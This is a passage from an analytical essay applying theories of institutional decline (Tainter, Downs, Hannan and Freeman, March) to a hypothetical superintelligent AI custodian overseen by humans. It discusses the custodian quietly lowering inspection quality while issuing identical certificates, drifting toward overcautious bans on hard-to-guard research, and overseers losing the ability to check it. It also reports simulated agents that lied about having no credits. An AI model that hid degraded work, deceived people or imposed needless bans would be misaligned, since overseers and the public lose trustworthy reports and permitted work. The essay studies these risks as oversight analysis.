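Most of the conditions for Tainter's mechanism don't involve human members and would hold for a custodian. Problems would keep arriving, it would first use the solutions that need the fewest resources, solutions would need upkeep, and its energy and hardware would be finite.

A superintelligent custodian would escape some of the burdens that human states bear. Its copies would not expect bounties or resist the closure of their department. They could also share information that human offices keep from each other. The Astral Codex Ten review describes how the reviewer's housemate wrote a program to list open COVID vaccination appointments in Indiana, because the state's website did not. The state blocked the program, although both sides wanted people vaccinated. Copies with one goal and one database should rarely waste effort this way.

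Greater intelligence could reduce the resources each solution requires, which would move the curve outward without changing its shape. If the research effort needed for steady growth kept doubling every 13 years, an AI ten times as efficient as human researchers would use up its advantage in about 43 years. A thousandfold advantage would last about 130 years, and a millionfold advantage about 260. These figures extend a trend from one country far beyond the data, and the custodian could also add hardware. But a custodian has to last for centuries, and if difficulty grows exponentially, even a very large advantage could run out in that time.

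The custodian would do better to change the shape of the curve by finding solutions that need no upkeep. The clearest example is the eradication of smallpox, which freed resources by letting countries stop vaccinating everyone against it. Tainter (2006) acknowledges that some innovations lower costs as they add complexity. Steam engines, for example, pumped water out of coal mines, which made coal cheaper and further engines more worthwhile. A superintelligence might find many more solutions of both kinds. It would still have to maintain defenses against any threat that someone could recreate, including smallpox, whose genetic sequence is public.

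### The custodian's overhead

A custodian would spend much of its effort watching for danger. At the $10 an hour Forethought gave for suitable hardware in 2022, full-time AI watchers would cost about $88,000 per person each year, several times the world's average income. Lighter surveillance and cheaper computing would reduce this cost but not eliminate it.

The copies would also have to check each other. If every copy checked every other, a thousand copies would need about half a million checks, and a million copies would need about 500 billion. If each copy checked only five others, a million copies would need 5 million checks, and checking would stay a constant share of the work as the number of copies grew. But this would be less safe, because a corrupted group would be more likely to be checked only by its own members.

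Defence against weapons that nobody has invented yet may take more of a custodian's resources than anything else. People rarely forget how to make a weapon, so each new kind adds a permanent task. Europe's arms races show how the burden can grow. Several states increased their armies tenfold between 1500 and 1700, and the cost of fielding a soldier rose by 500% in the decades before 1630. Most of that spending brought no lasting security, because rivals matched it. A custodian would face a similar race against small groups whose tools improved every year, even though it has no rival to match its defences.

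What matters is how the cost of protection grows relative to the economy. Let $s_0$ be the share of output that protection takes at the start, $p$ its yearly growth and $g$ the growth of the economy. After $t$ years the share is

$$s_t = s_0\left(\frac{1+p}{1+g}\right)^t$$

The table starts with protection at 1% of output.

| Growth of economy | Growth of protection costs | Share after 100 years | Share after 400 years |
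|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 2% | 3% | 2.7% | 50% |
| 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 0% | 1% | 2.7% | 54% |

In the third row, protection would consume the entire economy after about 470 years. A difference of one percentage point determines whether the custodian becomes almost free or unaffordable.

Nuclear weapons probably belong in the first row. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only specialised plants produce in quantity. The number of these plants need not grow as the world gets richer, so inspectors can watch them all at a fairly steady cost.

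Engineered pathogens look more like the third row. Suppose the number of biology laboratories grows with the economy at 2% a year. If their equipment also becomes more capable, so that properly inspecting each laboratory takes 1% more work every year, the total work of inspection grows by about 3% a year. The custodian could avoid this growth by building safeguards into the machines, so that it needed to inspect only their manufacturers.

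Policing in the United States provides weak evidence of diminishing returns. Tainter reports that between 1960 and 1973, recorded crime rose by 258% and spending on law enforcement by 332%. Spending per recorded crime therefore rose by about a fifth, though inflation may account for that. Crime is also a poor guide to catastrophe, because a society can survive thousands of police failures a year but perhaps not one failure by a superintelligent custodian.

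The overseers' work would grow as well. Ten overseers who each work 2,000 hours a year could spend 20 hours a year on each of 1,000 defences. If the number of defences doubled every 50 years, they would have 75 minutes a year for each after two centuries. Appointing more people would make oversight more complex, and relying on AI assistants would leave the overseers dependent on tools they may be unable to check. Meanwhile, the custodian could stay within its budget by inspecting less thoroughly and issuing the same certificates, much as emperors reduced the silver in their coins. With so little time for each defence, the overseers would be unlikely to notice.

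### Simplifying on purpose

Few states have simplified themselves deliberately. Tainter's main example is the Byzantine Empire, the surviving eastern half of Rome. In the seventh century, it lost its richest provinces to Arab armies and could no longer pay its soldiers, even after halving their wages twice. Around 659 it gave them land in return for hereditary military service. It merged civil administration into the army and let most of its finance offices shrink. Soldiers fed themselves and fought for their own farms, and after 840 the empire nearly doubled in size.

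The Byzantine Empire simplified only when it was close to destruction. Tainter thinks that societies can't usually cut their consumption voluntarily over the long term, because officials defend their posts and subjects defend their benefits. A state that simplifies also risks conquest by a neighbour that doesn't. Modern nations have the same problem, so Tainter expects the next collapse to be global.

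A custodian would face none of these obstacles. It has no neighbour of comparable strength, and a copy that wants only human safety has no reason to resist being switched off. It could regularly review its defences and drop any that weren't worth the resources they used. Tainter's theory depends less on human members than any other theory covered so far, yet a sound custodian may be better able than any human state to avoid the decline Tainter describes, because it can simplify before it is forced to.

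It is hard to know what a defence is worth. Suppose one costs $10 billion a year and removes a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a plague that would kill a billion people. It saves 100,000 lives a year on average, at $100,000 each, which many governments would consider cheap. But if the custodian dropped it, there would be a 99% chance that no such plague occurred for a century, which would make the defence look like a waste. The custodian would have to judge the defence using its models of the threat, and its overseers would have to trust that judgment.

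A full collapse would also leave people much worse off than it left Roman peasants, who could give up the empire because a small kingdom could defend them. No province can defend itself alone against a pathogen released on another continent, so the world would lose most of its protection if the custodian broke up into regional guardians. If the custodian's costs rise, people are therefore more likely to stay and pay more than to leave.

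People might bear the burden of protection through bans rather than taxes. The cheapest way for a custodian to simplify its work is to forbid whatever is hard to guard. If it closed every private biology laboratory, it would no longer have to pay for inspecting them, but patients would miss out on new medicines. Stopping all new technology would move the world from the third row of the table to the fourth, where protection takes 1% of output forever. A custodian that judged itself only by the safety it achieved for a given budget would drift towards such bans without any change in its goals. To prevent this, the founders would have to make it count what people lose through each ban as part of the cost of protection.

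## Downs's life cycle of bureaus and the accumulation of rules

Every ban a custodian imposes is a rule that people have to learn and somebody has to interpret. Government offices collect such rules as they age. The economist Anthony Downs explained why in a paper, *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), and a book, *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967).

A *bureau*, in Downs's sense, is an organisation so large that its leaders personally know fewer than half of its members. Its full-time staff depend on it for most of their income and are promoted based on performance. It doesn't sell most of its output, so profit can't be used to judge whether the work is worth doing. The Soviet central planning agency and the University of California were both bureaus.

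### From zealots to conservers

Downs assumed that officials act at least partly from self-interest, and he sorted them by what they want. *Climbers* want power, income and prestige. *Conservers* want to keep what they have, so they oppose change. *Zealots* are loyal to one narrow policy, *advocates* to their whole organisation and *statesmen* to the nation.

1. Zealots found the bureau to pursue a new idea.
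2. The idea wins support and the bureau grows fast. Growth opens senior posts, so climbers join and the level of talent rises.
3. Growth slows and promotions become rare.
4. Climbers leave for organisations that are still growing.
5. The officials who joined during the boom reach middle age together. They have little left to win, and many of them become conservers.
6. The bureau has meanwhile turned what it learned into rules, and its officials care more about preserving the organisation than about doing its work.

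Campbell (2013), in *A Critical Review of Classic Comparative Bureaucracy Literature*, describes a related "rigidity cycle". The more levels there are between the officials who do the work and those who approve it, the harder it is for the bureau to act. The economist Arnold Kling recognised the early stages of Downs's life cycle from experience, recalling in *Anthony Downs on Personalities within Organizations* that Freddie Mac, the American mortgage company, was full of climbers when he joined.

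Peirce (1981), in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Labor Market*, objected that Downs's types "rationalize everything and predict nothing", because an analyst would have to examine each official's psychology before forecasting the bureau's behavior. The objection works against the types on their own but is weaker against the life cycle, since anyone can measure how fast a bureau is growing and check whether its ambitious staff leave when growth stops.

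### Steps that need careers and steps that don't

The table separates the causes in Downs's account and applies each to the custodian.

| Step | Cause | Would it affect the custodian? |
|---|---|---|
| Climbers arrive and leave | Careers | No |
| Staff grow cautious together | Careers and ageing | No |
| Officials distort reports in their own favour | Careers | Only if sub-agents have local targets |
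| Decisions pass through more levels | Size | Yes, if copies must approve each other's work |
| Lessons become written rules | Memory | Yes |
| Old rules require further rules | Memory | Yes |

Large organisations can resist change even when nobody in them has bad motives. If a proposal has to pass six reviewers, and each independently approves nine proposals in ten, only about 53% get through. Downs regarded much bureaucratic behaviour as sensible. Changing how a large organisation works takes substantial resources, so refusing most suggestions is rational. Rules are also a rational way to handle decisions and communication.

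Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, showed that even a firm that only wants profit should be biased towards the status quo. A simple version of the argument runs as follows. Suppose that a change picked at random would be worse than present practice by $m$ on average, that the true values of possible changes have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that the firm's estimates contain random error with a standard deviation of $\tau$. If both follow normal distributions, the firm should accept a change only if its estimated benefit $s$ satisfies

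$$s > m\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}$$

A successful firm has a larger $m$, because a random change would do more damage, so it should demand more of each proposal. A custodian would judge proposals better than any firm, which means a lower $\tau$, and halving $\tau$ cuts the required benefit to a quarter. But the better the custodian was already doing its job, the higher $m$ would be. It could therefore become very reluctant to change its rules even though nothing had gone wrong with its goals.

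### How long agencies last

Downs thought that established bureaus rarely disappear: "few die and none retire". Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, found that only 27 of the US federal agencies that existed in 1923, or about 15%, had disappeared by 1973. That is a rate of disappearance of roughly 1 in 300 a year. However, comparing two dates leaves out every agency that the government created and closed in between.

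The political scientist David Lewis later found that 251 of the 426 agencies founded since 1946 (59%) had ceased to exist by 1997, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Glor (2013) compared published studies of organisational deaths and was surprised to find that the American federal government had the highest average death rates, ahead of private companies.

Downs may still be right about old bureaus. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested his claim that bureaus become less likely to die as they age, and found that the risk of termination peaks at about five years and then falls. Young agencies are therefore in more danger than he supposed. Closing an agency doesn't necessarily remove its rules, because another agency often takes over the laws it enforced.

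### A century of rules at Stanford

*The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), by James March, Martin Schulz and Xueguang Zhou, is the most detailed study of how rules accumulate. It follows Stanford University's written rules from the university's founding in 1891 until 1987, as enrollment grew from 500 to more than 12,500. Vakkuri (2002) reports in *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto*, a Finnish review of the book, that Stanford created more rules than it abolished, but the total number did not grow exponentially.

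New administrative rules tended to follow problems such as cuts in public funding, new government regulation or the opening of new departments. The university's size had no direct effect on the number of rules. March and his colleagues suspect that earlier researchers mistook effects of an organisation's history for effects of its size. Rules that had changed often were likely to change again, and changing one rule tended to lead to changes in related ones.

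Schulz (1998) used records from a large American research university to test whether rules lead to more rules. He found that the university produced new rules more slowly as the number of existing ones rose. He argues that officials apply existing rules to new problems instead of writing new ones. For example, an official who already has a rule on laboratory visitors will apply it to a visiting robot without asking whether robots need their own rule.

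This is reassuring about the number of rules but not their quality. Business Psychology's *Latest Findings* reports that Schulz found such stretching very common and doubted that old rules were the best response to new problems. He recommended abandoning rules wholesale or giving each an expiry date. For a custodian, rule-stretching would be hard to distinguish from drift, because the text of the rules would stay the same while their effect changed.

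Laws can also shrink. Jennings, Schulz and colleagues (2005), in *Weber and Legal Rule Evolution*, found that a regional water law became shorter overall over 90 years, with long periods of gradual expansion followed by rapid collapses. They trace the expansions to court interpretations, changes of governing party and shocks such as war. Most of the expansion came from revising existing sections, so a count of rules can miss it. Osadchiy, in *The Dynamics of Formal Organization*, cites a study of a German bank that changed its 246 personnel rules 655 times in 18 years, an average of about once every seven years per rule.

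These are studies of single organisations and a single law, and they cover only written rules. The rules of the US federal government as a whole have kept growing. The Code of Federal Regulations, which contains federal agencies' permanent rules, had roughly 10,000 pages in 1950, 71,000 in 1975 and 188,000 in 2021. It grew by about 2,500 pages a year in both periods, so its percentage growth slowed from about 8% a year to 2%. This resembles Stanford's pattern, although page counts are a poor measure of how much rules restrict anyone.

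### Precedents, promises and a charter

A superintelligent custodian would need few rules for its own use. Human officials rely on rules because they can't think through every case, but the custodian could work out most decisions directly from its mandate. Its rules would mainly serve people, who need to know in advance what it will allow. Overseers also need them, because a decision that breaks a published rule is much easier to question than one based on reasoning they can't reconstruct.

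It would collect these rules in at least three ways. The first is by interpreting its charter. If the charter tells it to prevent catastrophes, somebody will eventually ask whether a famine that kills two million people counts. Its answer becomes a precedent, and treating the next famine differently would look arbitrary or corrupt. The water law grew through court rulings in much the same way.

The custodian would also make commitments to people. Suppose it promises a religious community that it will never put sensors in its temples. Later it has to decide what counts as a temple, who speaks for the community after a schism, and how to inspect goods that pass through temple grounds. Each answer is another rule, and the custodian can't freely repeal any of them while the promise stands. *Do Rules Breed Rules?* (2016), a study of the Dutch gas company Gasunie, examined a similar process in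 which rules made outside a company lead it to write its own.

Incidents are the third source of rules. After a near miss at a laboratory, it is easy to write a rule against whatever caused it, but before the rule can be repealed, someone has to show that repeal is safe.

### When the stock of rules levels off

Let $R_t$ be the number of rules in year $t$. Suppose that $a$ incidents a year each add one rule, that every existing rule gives rise to $b$ further rules a year, and that the custodian repeals a fraction $d$ of its rules each year. Then

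$$R_{t+1} = R_t + a + bR_t - dR_t$$

If $d$ is greater than $b$, the stock settles at

$$R^* = \frac{a}{d-b}$$

If $d$ is equal to or smaller than $b$, the number of rules grows without limit. The table starts with no rules and adds ten a year at first. The fourth row follows Schulz's finding instead of the equation, and uses an invented assumption that the number of new rules halves for every hundred already in force.

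| New rules | Repeals | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a year | 5% of the stock a year | 199 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 a year | 0.5% of the stock a year | 788 | 1,987 | 2,000 |
| 10 a year | 5 rules a year | 500 | 5,000 | No limit |
| 10 a year, halving with every 100 rules | None | about 300 | about 610 | No limit, but ever slower |
| 10 a year, plus 2 for every 100 rules | 1% of the stock a year | 1,705 | about 21 million | No limit |

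The third row represents a review office with a fixed staff. It repeals as many rules when there are 5,000 as when there are 500, so it never catches up. The federal regulations, with their steady 2,500 pages a year, look most like this row. A custodian could avoid the problem by adding enough copies of itself to review every rule every year.

The custodian's standard of proof would limit its repeal of rules more than a shortage of reviewers would. Suppose a rule guards against a disaster that would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year without it. Disaster-free years with the rule in force don't show what would happen without it. Showing from experience alone that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence, would take about 3,000 disaster-free years without the rule. If the custodian accepts nothing less, the repeal rate $d$ is effectively zero for every rule against a rare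 disaster. Ten incidents a year, each adding one such rule, would then leave 10,000 rules after a millennium, even if no rule gave rise to another.

Expiry dates reverse the burden of proof. If every rule lapses after 20 years and the custodian renews 60% of those that come up, the average rule lasts 50 years and the number of rules settles at 500. As with costly defences, the custodian would have to rely on its models of the threat when deciding whether to renew a rule against a rare disaster.

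The custodian could apply 21 million rules without error. A laboratory director couldn't read them all and would have to ask the custodian what was allowed. That might work very well day to day, but people would depend on the custodian's own account of the rules that limit it.

### Fifteen days of self-government

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a constitution and let them add to it. The researchers work for Emergence AI, the company that built the simulation. They ran five towns for 15 days, each with ten agents in the same ten roles. Four towns each used a different language model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models.

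The agents constantly lost energy and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned by presenting their achievements and winning their neighbours' votes. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception from the start. Any agent could go to the town hall and propose a change, and if 70% of the votes were in favour, a separate administrator program carried it out.

| Model in the town | New constitutional articles | Agents alive at the end | Voting |
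|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Mixture of all four | 15 | 3 | Most votes of any town, about half in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 10 | Between 55% and 85% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | A few proposals before the last agent died, within four days |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 0 | No votes |

The Claude town recorded no thefts, assaults or arson. Its new articles covered subjects such as a tax on inaction and standards for falsifiable claims. But it also had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits and falsely claimed to have none. In the Gemini town, crimes accumulated steadily even though the town added 12 articles. The GPT-5 mini agents had few conflicts but never voted on anything, and all of them died. This suggests that too few working rules can be as fatal as disorder, at least in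 a town where survival depends on cooperation.

These agents had no careers, but their instructions gave them some of the same incentives. Each agent had a need called "influence", which it could restore by getting a proposal accepted at the town hall. One of the ten roles had the goal of submitting proposals, starting collaborations and running experiments at the highest rate in the city. In Downs's terms, the designers had populated the towns with climbers. This incentive may explain some of the 32 articles, although the towns that produced none had the same incentive. The designers also told agents not to vote for everything, but the Claude agents cast only about seven votes against.

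At roughly two articles a day, the Claude constitution would have gained almost 800 in a year. We can't tell whether its growth would have slowed, as Stanford's did, because the experiment was short and counted additions but not repeals. Akkil and colleagues also warn against treating the results as a ranking of models. They reported one representative run for each town, though repeated runs went broadly the same way, and they used cheaper models instead of each company's best.

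Other simulations offer even less evidence about how agents' rules change over time. Two well-known predecessors, Smallville and Project Sid, covered at most seven simulated days and twelve game days respectively. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) compared fixed sets of rules modelled on seven historical governments. Its results still bear on Downs's rigidity cycle, because two of the designs had review stages that could send work back for revision.

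Review made up one of six stages in the design based on Tang China and five of nine in the one based on the US federal government. With the model MiniMax M2.5, the Tang design completed 88.2% of tasks, the federal one 43.0%, and a single agent without reviewers 31.1%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the order reversed, at 27.2%, 51.1% and 63.8%. In one known failure of such designs, reviewers keep rejecting the work until the permitted steps run out. A review stage can therefore help or do great harm depending on whether the agents can satisfy the reviewer, even if the reviewer has no career to protect.

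### The office that watches the custodian

Downs proposed a law that applies to human oversight of the custodian: "Any attempt to control one complex organization tends to generate another." His examples were the two offices that watched over federal spending, the Bureau of the Budget and the General Accounting Office. The custodian's overseers would need inspectors, lawyers and analysts, and that staff would meet every part of his definition of a bureau.

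An office that inspects the custodian could go through this life cycle unusually quickly. The first inspectors would be zealots who had argued for strict oversight before the custodian existed. The office would grow fast for a few years, then stop growing because nothing was going wrong. Climbers would leave for work where they could achieve something visible. The conservers who remained would add an item to the inspection checklist after each minor error and remove none, because nobody is blamed for asking an unnecessary question.

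The custodian could complete a checklist of any length perfectly, so longer checklists would produce cleaner reports without testing it any harder. Downs also thought that senior officials fear outside investigations because they know how much of their subordinates' activity has nothing to do with official goals. Officials with that fear would be slow to admit that their inspections had stopped working, and even slower to suspend a custodian that had passed all of them.

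## Structural inertia and competency traps

Old organisations change slowly partly because some officials have stopped hoping for promotion. In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman proposed another reason, which would apply even if every official welcomed change. They argued that organisations have *structural inertia*, meaning that their core features change more slowly than the world around them.

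### Why survivors resist change

In their account, inertia is a side effect of the qualities that help organisations survive.

1. Customers, courts and investors prefer to deal with organisations that are reliable and accountable. A reliable organisation does work of much the same quality every time. An accountable one can show afterwards how it reached a decision and what it did with the money.
2. An organisation can do this only if it has the same structure tomorrow as today, so it turns its practices into routines.
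3. Organisations that can't reproduce their structure lose support and die more often.
4. The routines that make a structure easy to reproduce also make it hard to change, so most survivors resist change.

An organisation's core features are its mission, form of authority, basic technology and the kind of customer it serves. Changing any of them makes an old organisation unreliable for a while, because its members must learn new jobs and outsiders must learn to trust it again.

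Suppose an industry has 50 flexible firms, of which 4% fail each year, and 50 rigid firms, of which 2% fail. After 50 years about 6 flexible and 18 rigid firms are left, so the industry has become much more rigid even though no firm has changed. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) derived this result formally for any closed population of organisations. *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited III* adds that selection favours inertia more strongly when organisations are worse at foreseeing the consequences of a change.

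If surviving organisations rarely change, an industry adapts mainly by replacing its members, as when coach builders close and car makers open. This requires a population of organisations, some of which must fail.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) tested it on American airlines and found that changing core features was unrelated to survival. In 1993, the same researchers and William Barnett found that change raised the risk of failure among Finnish newspapers, as if the newspaper were new again. The claim that age slows change has better support. *Age-Related Structural Inertia* (Le Mens, Hannan and Polos, 2015) used patent citations to map firms' positions in a space of technologies and found that older firms moved through it more slowly.

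Human politics may explain much of that slowness. De Figueiredo and Rider (2015), in *Why Are Firms Rigid?*, found that young hedge funds outperformed old ones before and after launching a new fund. They attributed the older firms' rigidity more to internal politics over which projects to choose than to the cost of carrying them out. If that holds outside hedge funds, a custodian whose copies had no private interests would avoid much of the problem.

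### How the risk of failure changes with age

Researchers have described four ways in which an organisation's risk of failure can depend on its age.

| Pattern | Risk of failure | Proposed cause | Where a custodian might show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newness | Highest at the start, then falls | Members must learn their jobs and win outsiders' trust | At its founding and after each major upgrade |
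| Adolescence | Low at first, peaks after a few years, then falls | The founders' money and goodwill run out | When people forget the danger that led them to build it |
| Obsolescence | Rises in old age | The world changes and the organisation lags behind | In its methods and its reading of the mandate |
| Senescence | Rises in old age, even in an unchanging world | Rules, routines and internal friction pile up | In its stock of rules |

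Many early studies found that the risk of failure falls with age. But old organisations tend to be large, and large ones fail less often, so age can look protective when the real cause is size. David Barron, Elizabeth West and Hannan (1994) followed credit unions in New York City from 1914 to 1990 and found that, once they allowed for size, older credit unions were more likely to fail. We cannot tell from a rising risk alone whether obsolescence or senescence caused it. The pattern also does not hold everywhere. American federal agencies are closer to the adolescent pattern, with a risk that peaks at about five years.

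A later synthesis explains how an organisation can become better at its job and still become obsolete. Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos, in *Organizational Obsolescence, Drifting Tastes, and Age-Dependence in Organizational Life Chances*, separate how well an offer fits what people want, its intrinsic appeal $\hat\alpha$, from how well the producer delivers it, its engagement $\epsilon$. Actual appeal is

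$$\alpha = \hat\alpha \cdot g(\epsilon)$$

where $g$ rises with engagement but never exceeds 1. Suppose a young restaurant offers a cuisine with an intrinsic appeal of 100 and, being inexperienced, achieves half of it. Thirty years later it achieves 95%, but tastes have moved and the intrinsic appeal is 40. Actual appeal has fallen from 50 to 38, although the cooking has never been better. Once income no longer covers fixed costs, the restaurant uses up its reserves and its risk of closing rises. This can happen without stronger competitors. When Le Mens and colleagues fitted a version of their model to data on American microbreweries and brewpubs, they found that brewpubs do become obsolete.

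A custodian could become very good at guarding against the dangers of its first century while the society it protects came to need and want protection from other things. A restaurant finds out that tastes have changed when its tables are empty, but a custodian that needs no customers could fall just as far behind without losing anything. Its overseers would therefore have to ask people directly whether the protection still suits them.

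### Competency traps

An organisation can also fall behind through what Barbara Levitt and James March (1988) called a *competency trap*, in which it keeps using an inferior method because long practice has made that method work better than a superior one it has hardly tried. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), March traced the trap to the difference between *exploitation*, or refining what one knows, and *exploration*, or trying what one doesn't. Exploitation brings rewards sooner and with more certainty, so an organisation that learns from its own results learns to explore less.

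Suppose a method's output is its potential multiplied by the organisation's skill at it. The old method has a potential of 100, and the organisation starts with 90% of the possible skill. The new method has a potential of 150, but the organisation starts with 40%. Each year of using a method closes a tenth of the remaining gap in skill at that method.

| Year of use | Output of old method | Output of new method |
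|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 60 |
| 3 | 92 | 77 |
| 5 | 93 | 91 |
| 6 | 94 | 97 |
| 11 | 97 | 119 |

The new method produces more per year than the old one from the sixth year, and its total output overtakes the old method's in the eleventh. An organisation that tries the new method for two years sees only losses and goes back to the old one.

If the output were protection against pandemics, millions of people might die during the five bad years. A custodian would have good reason to refuse those years every time somebody proposed a better method. It could run the old and new systems side by side, but then it would pay for both during every trial.

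### March's simulation

March used a simulation to show how a whole organisation can stop learning. The simulated organisation has 50 members, and its world consists of 30 yes-or-no facts. Each member starts with a random belief, or no belief, about each fact. The organisation also has a *code*, its official view of the world, which starts empty. Two things happen in each period.

1. Wherever the code has a view that differs from a member's, the member adopts the code's view with probability $p_1$. March called this socialisation.
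2. The code learns from the members who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with it about a fact, it switches to their view with probability $1-(1-p_2)^k$, where $k$ is the number who disagree minus the number who agree.

For example, suppose seven members are more accurate than the code, and five of them disagree with it about some fact. Then $k$ is 3, and with $p_2=0.5$ the code changes on that fact with a probability of 87.5%. If only four disagree, $k$ is 1 and the probability is 50%.

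In March's simulation, members and the organisational code end up with identical beliefs, some of them false, and learning stops. He ran each setting 80 times to measure how much the organisation knew by that point.

In March's model, the organization knew most when its code learned quickly from members who learned slowly from the code. Fast learners adopt the code's beliefs before it incorporates what they knew, whereas slow learners stay different long enough to correct it. A mixture of fast learners ($p_1=0.9$) and slow ones ($p_1=0.1$) also ended up knowing more than a uniform group with the same average learning speed. But until everyone agrees, the fast learners know more than the slow ones, partly by benefiting from the slow learners' differences, so March saw no obvious reason for anyone to volunteer to learn slowly.

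Replacing members can have the same effect. In some runs, each member had a fixed probability per period of being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs. Newcomers knew less than the people they replaced, which lowered the average member's knowledge. But when members adopted the code quickly, moderate turnover improved the code, because newcomers were occasionally right where everybody else was wrong. When members learned slowly, turnover only did harm.

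Turnover mattered most when the world changed. March let each fact reverse with a probability of 2% per period. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose for a while and then fell until it was no better than guessing. Once all the members agree, nobody is left to notice that a fact has reversed. If an organisation is right about a share $A_0$ of the facts when its beliefs freeze, and each fact reverses with probability $q$ per period, then after $t$ periods it will on average be right about

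$$A_t = \tfrac12 + \left(A_0-\tfrac12\right)(1-2q)^t$$

At the rate of change in March's model, an organisation that was correct on 90% of the facts and never updated its beliefs would be correct on 70% after 17 periods and 55% after 50. When a tenth of the members were replaced each period, the organisation's shared beliefs stayed moderately accurate indefinitely.

Later simulations gave broadly similar results. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* extended March's model and found that low turnover and freedom to experiment within limits both help. *Cautious Exploitation* found that an organisation can adapt well in many settings while mostly using the best method it knows, if it revises its beliefs slowly, so that one bad result doesn't make it write off an alternative.

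March's model includes no direct observation of the world. A custodian would observe the world constantly, so its beliefs about common events would not freeze, but it would have much less evidence about rare ones. If the best defence against an engineered pandemic changed, decades might pass before any event revealed the change. The model also assumes that members who know more than the code can be identified, which would be hard for beliefs about catastrophes nobody has experienced.

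### Copies that agree too soon

The custodian's copies could immediately share everything they learn, which would make them the fastest possible learners in March's terms. If one copy reached a wrong conclusion about a pathogen and the others adopted it overnight, no copy would still hold the belief that could have corrected it.

The custodian would also lack turnover in March's sense. March's newcomers helped because their beliefs varied, whereas copies restored to a tested state would all have the same old beliefs. A custodian could keep some copies isolated for years, train others on different evidence, and let the isolated ones challenge the rest. Unlike human slow learners, copies that wanted only human safety would not mind knowing less than the others.

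The human overseers would be replaced automatically as they died. This turnover could help the custodian as well as the overseers, because a newcomer who knows much less than the custodian might still be right where it is wrong. But March warned that turnover loses much of its value when recruits already share the organization's beliefs. Overseers who had learned everything they knew about catastrophe from the custodian would tell it little that it did not already believe.

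The selection that Hannan and Freeman describe can't make the custodian rigid, because it works on populations and there is only one custodian. For the same reason, no better-designed rival can replace it. But its overseers would demand the reliability and accountability that produce inertia in firms. They could hardly audit a system that reorganised itself every week, so they would have good reason to insist on stable methods, even after those methods became outdated.

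The founders would want inertia in the custodian's goals, which are among the core features that Hannan and Freeman expected to change least. But it is difficult to keep goals fixed and methods flexible when the same overseers, records and routines protect both.

### Exploring in simulation and redesigning on purpose

A superintelligence could try to escape the competency trap by practising in simulation. It could run an unfamiliar defence against a million invented plagues until it reached full skill, and switch only once the new method outperformed the old one. It would then skip the first five years in the table above. This strategy is strong wherever the custodian understands the system it simulates. For well-understood physics, it might never have to try an inferior method in the real world.

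But a simulation contains only what its maker puts into it. If the custodian wrongly believed that a certain family of viruses could not spread through the air, those viruses would never do so in its simulations. March's recruits who already resemble the code likewise add nothing new to it. Real trials would correct such errors, and the custodian could hold them where failure is survivable. It might let one region inspect laboratories by a new method for ten years, but only laboratories handling organisms that couldn't start a pandemic. March's work on competition supports this caution. He found that taking risks helps a contestant that must finish first among many but harms one that must avoid finishing near the bottom. The custodian is closer to the second case, since it has no rivals to beat and a great deal to lose.

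It could also redesign itself from time to time, instead of waiting for a competitor to replace it. Each redesign would bring some of the risk of newness. Let $R$ be the chance that a redesign goes fatally wrong, and let $g$ be the amount by which the yearly hazard rises for each year since the last one. If the custodian redesigns itself every $T$ years, ageing and redesign together add a yearly risk of about

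$$\frac{R}{T}+\frac{gT}{2}$$

which is lowest when $T=\sqrt{2R/g}$. The table uses a hazard that starts at 1 in 10,000 a year and rises by as much again every thousand years, which leaves a custodian that never redesigns itself almost no chance of lasting 10,000 years.

| Chance that a redesign goes fatally wrong | Best interval between redesigns | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| No redesigns | – | 0.25% |
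| 1 in 10 | about 1,400 years | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | about 450 years | 24% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 140 years | 32% |

Even a rather dangerous redesign is better than none here, but only because the calculation assumes that every redesign removes all the accumulated ageing. A custodian that had misread the world would make the same mistake in its simulations and pass it on to its successor. Predicting how a successor will behave is also harder than it looks, because the successor may be as complex as the system that designs it. If the hazard didn't rise with age, each redesign would add risk without any benefit, and the best policy would be to leave a sound custodian alone.

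### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A neural network that keeps training on new tasks can gradually become worse at learning them, a form of rigidity called *loss of plasticity*. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, then another two, and so on for 2,000 tasks. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, which is about as good as a simple linear model.

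As a remedy, they proposed *continual backpropagation*, which keeps resetting a small number of the network's least-used units to random values. Like March's newcomers, the reset units hold nothing the group has already learned, and they keep the whole able to learn. The researchers concluded that ordinary training methods alone are not enough for lasting learning, which needs a continual source of random variation. Clare Lyle and colleagues, also in 2024, found that loss of plasticity has several independent causes, and that combining two standard techniques prevented most of it in their tests.

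These were small networks trained on artificial sequences of tasks, and a large model that learns most of what it knows in one long training run may behave differently. The custodian could also train a fresh network on stored data whenever the old one became less able to learn. This is the kind of replacement Hannan and Freeman described, except that the old network would help choose the data and could pass on its mistakes.

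### Agents that voted down the laws they needed

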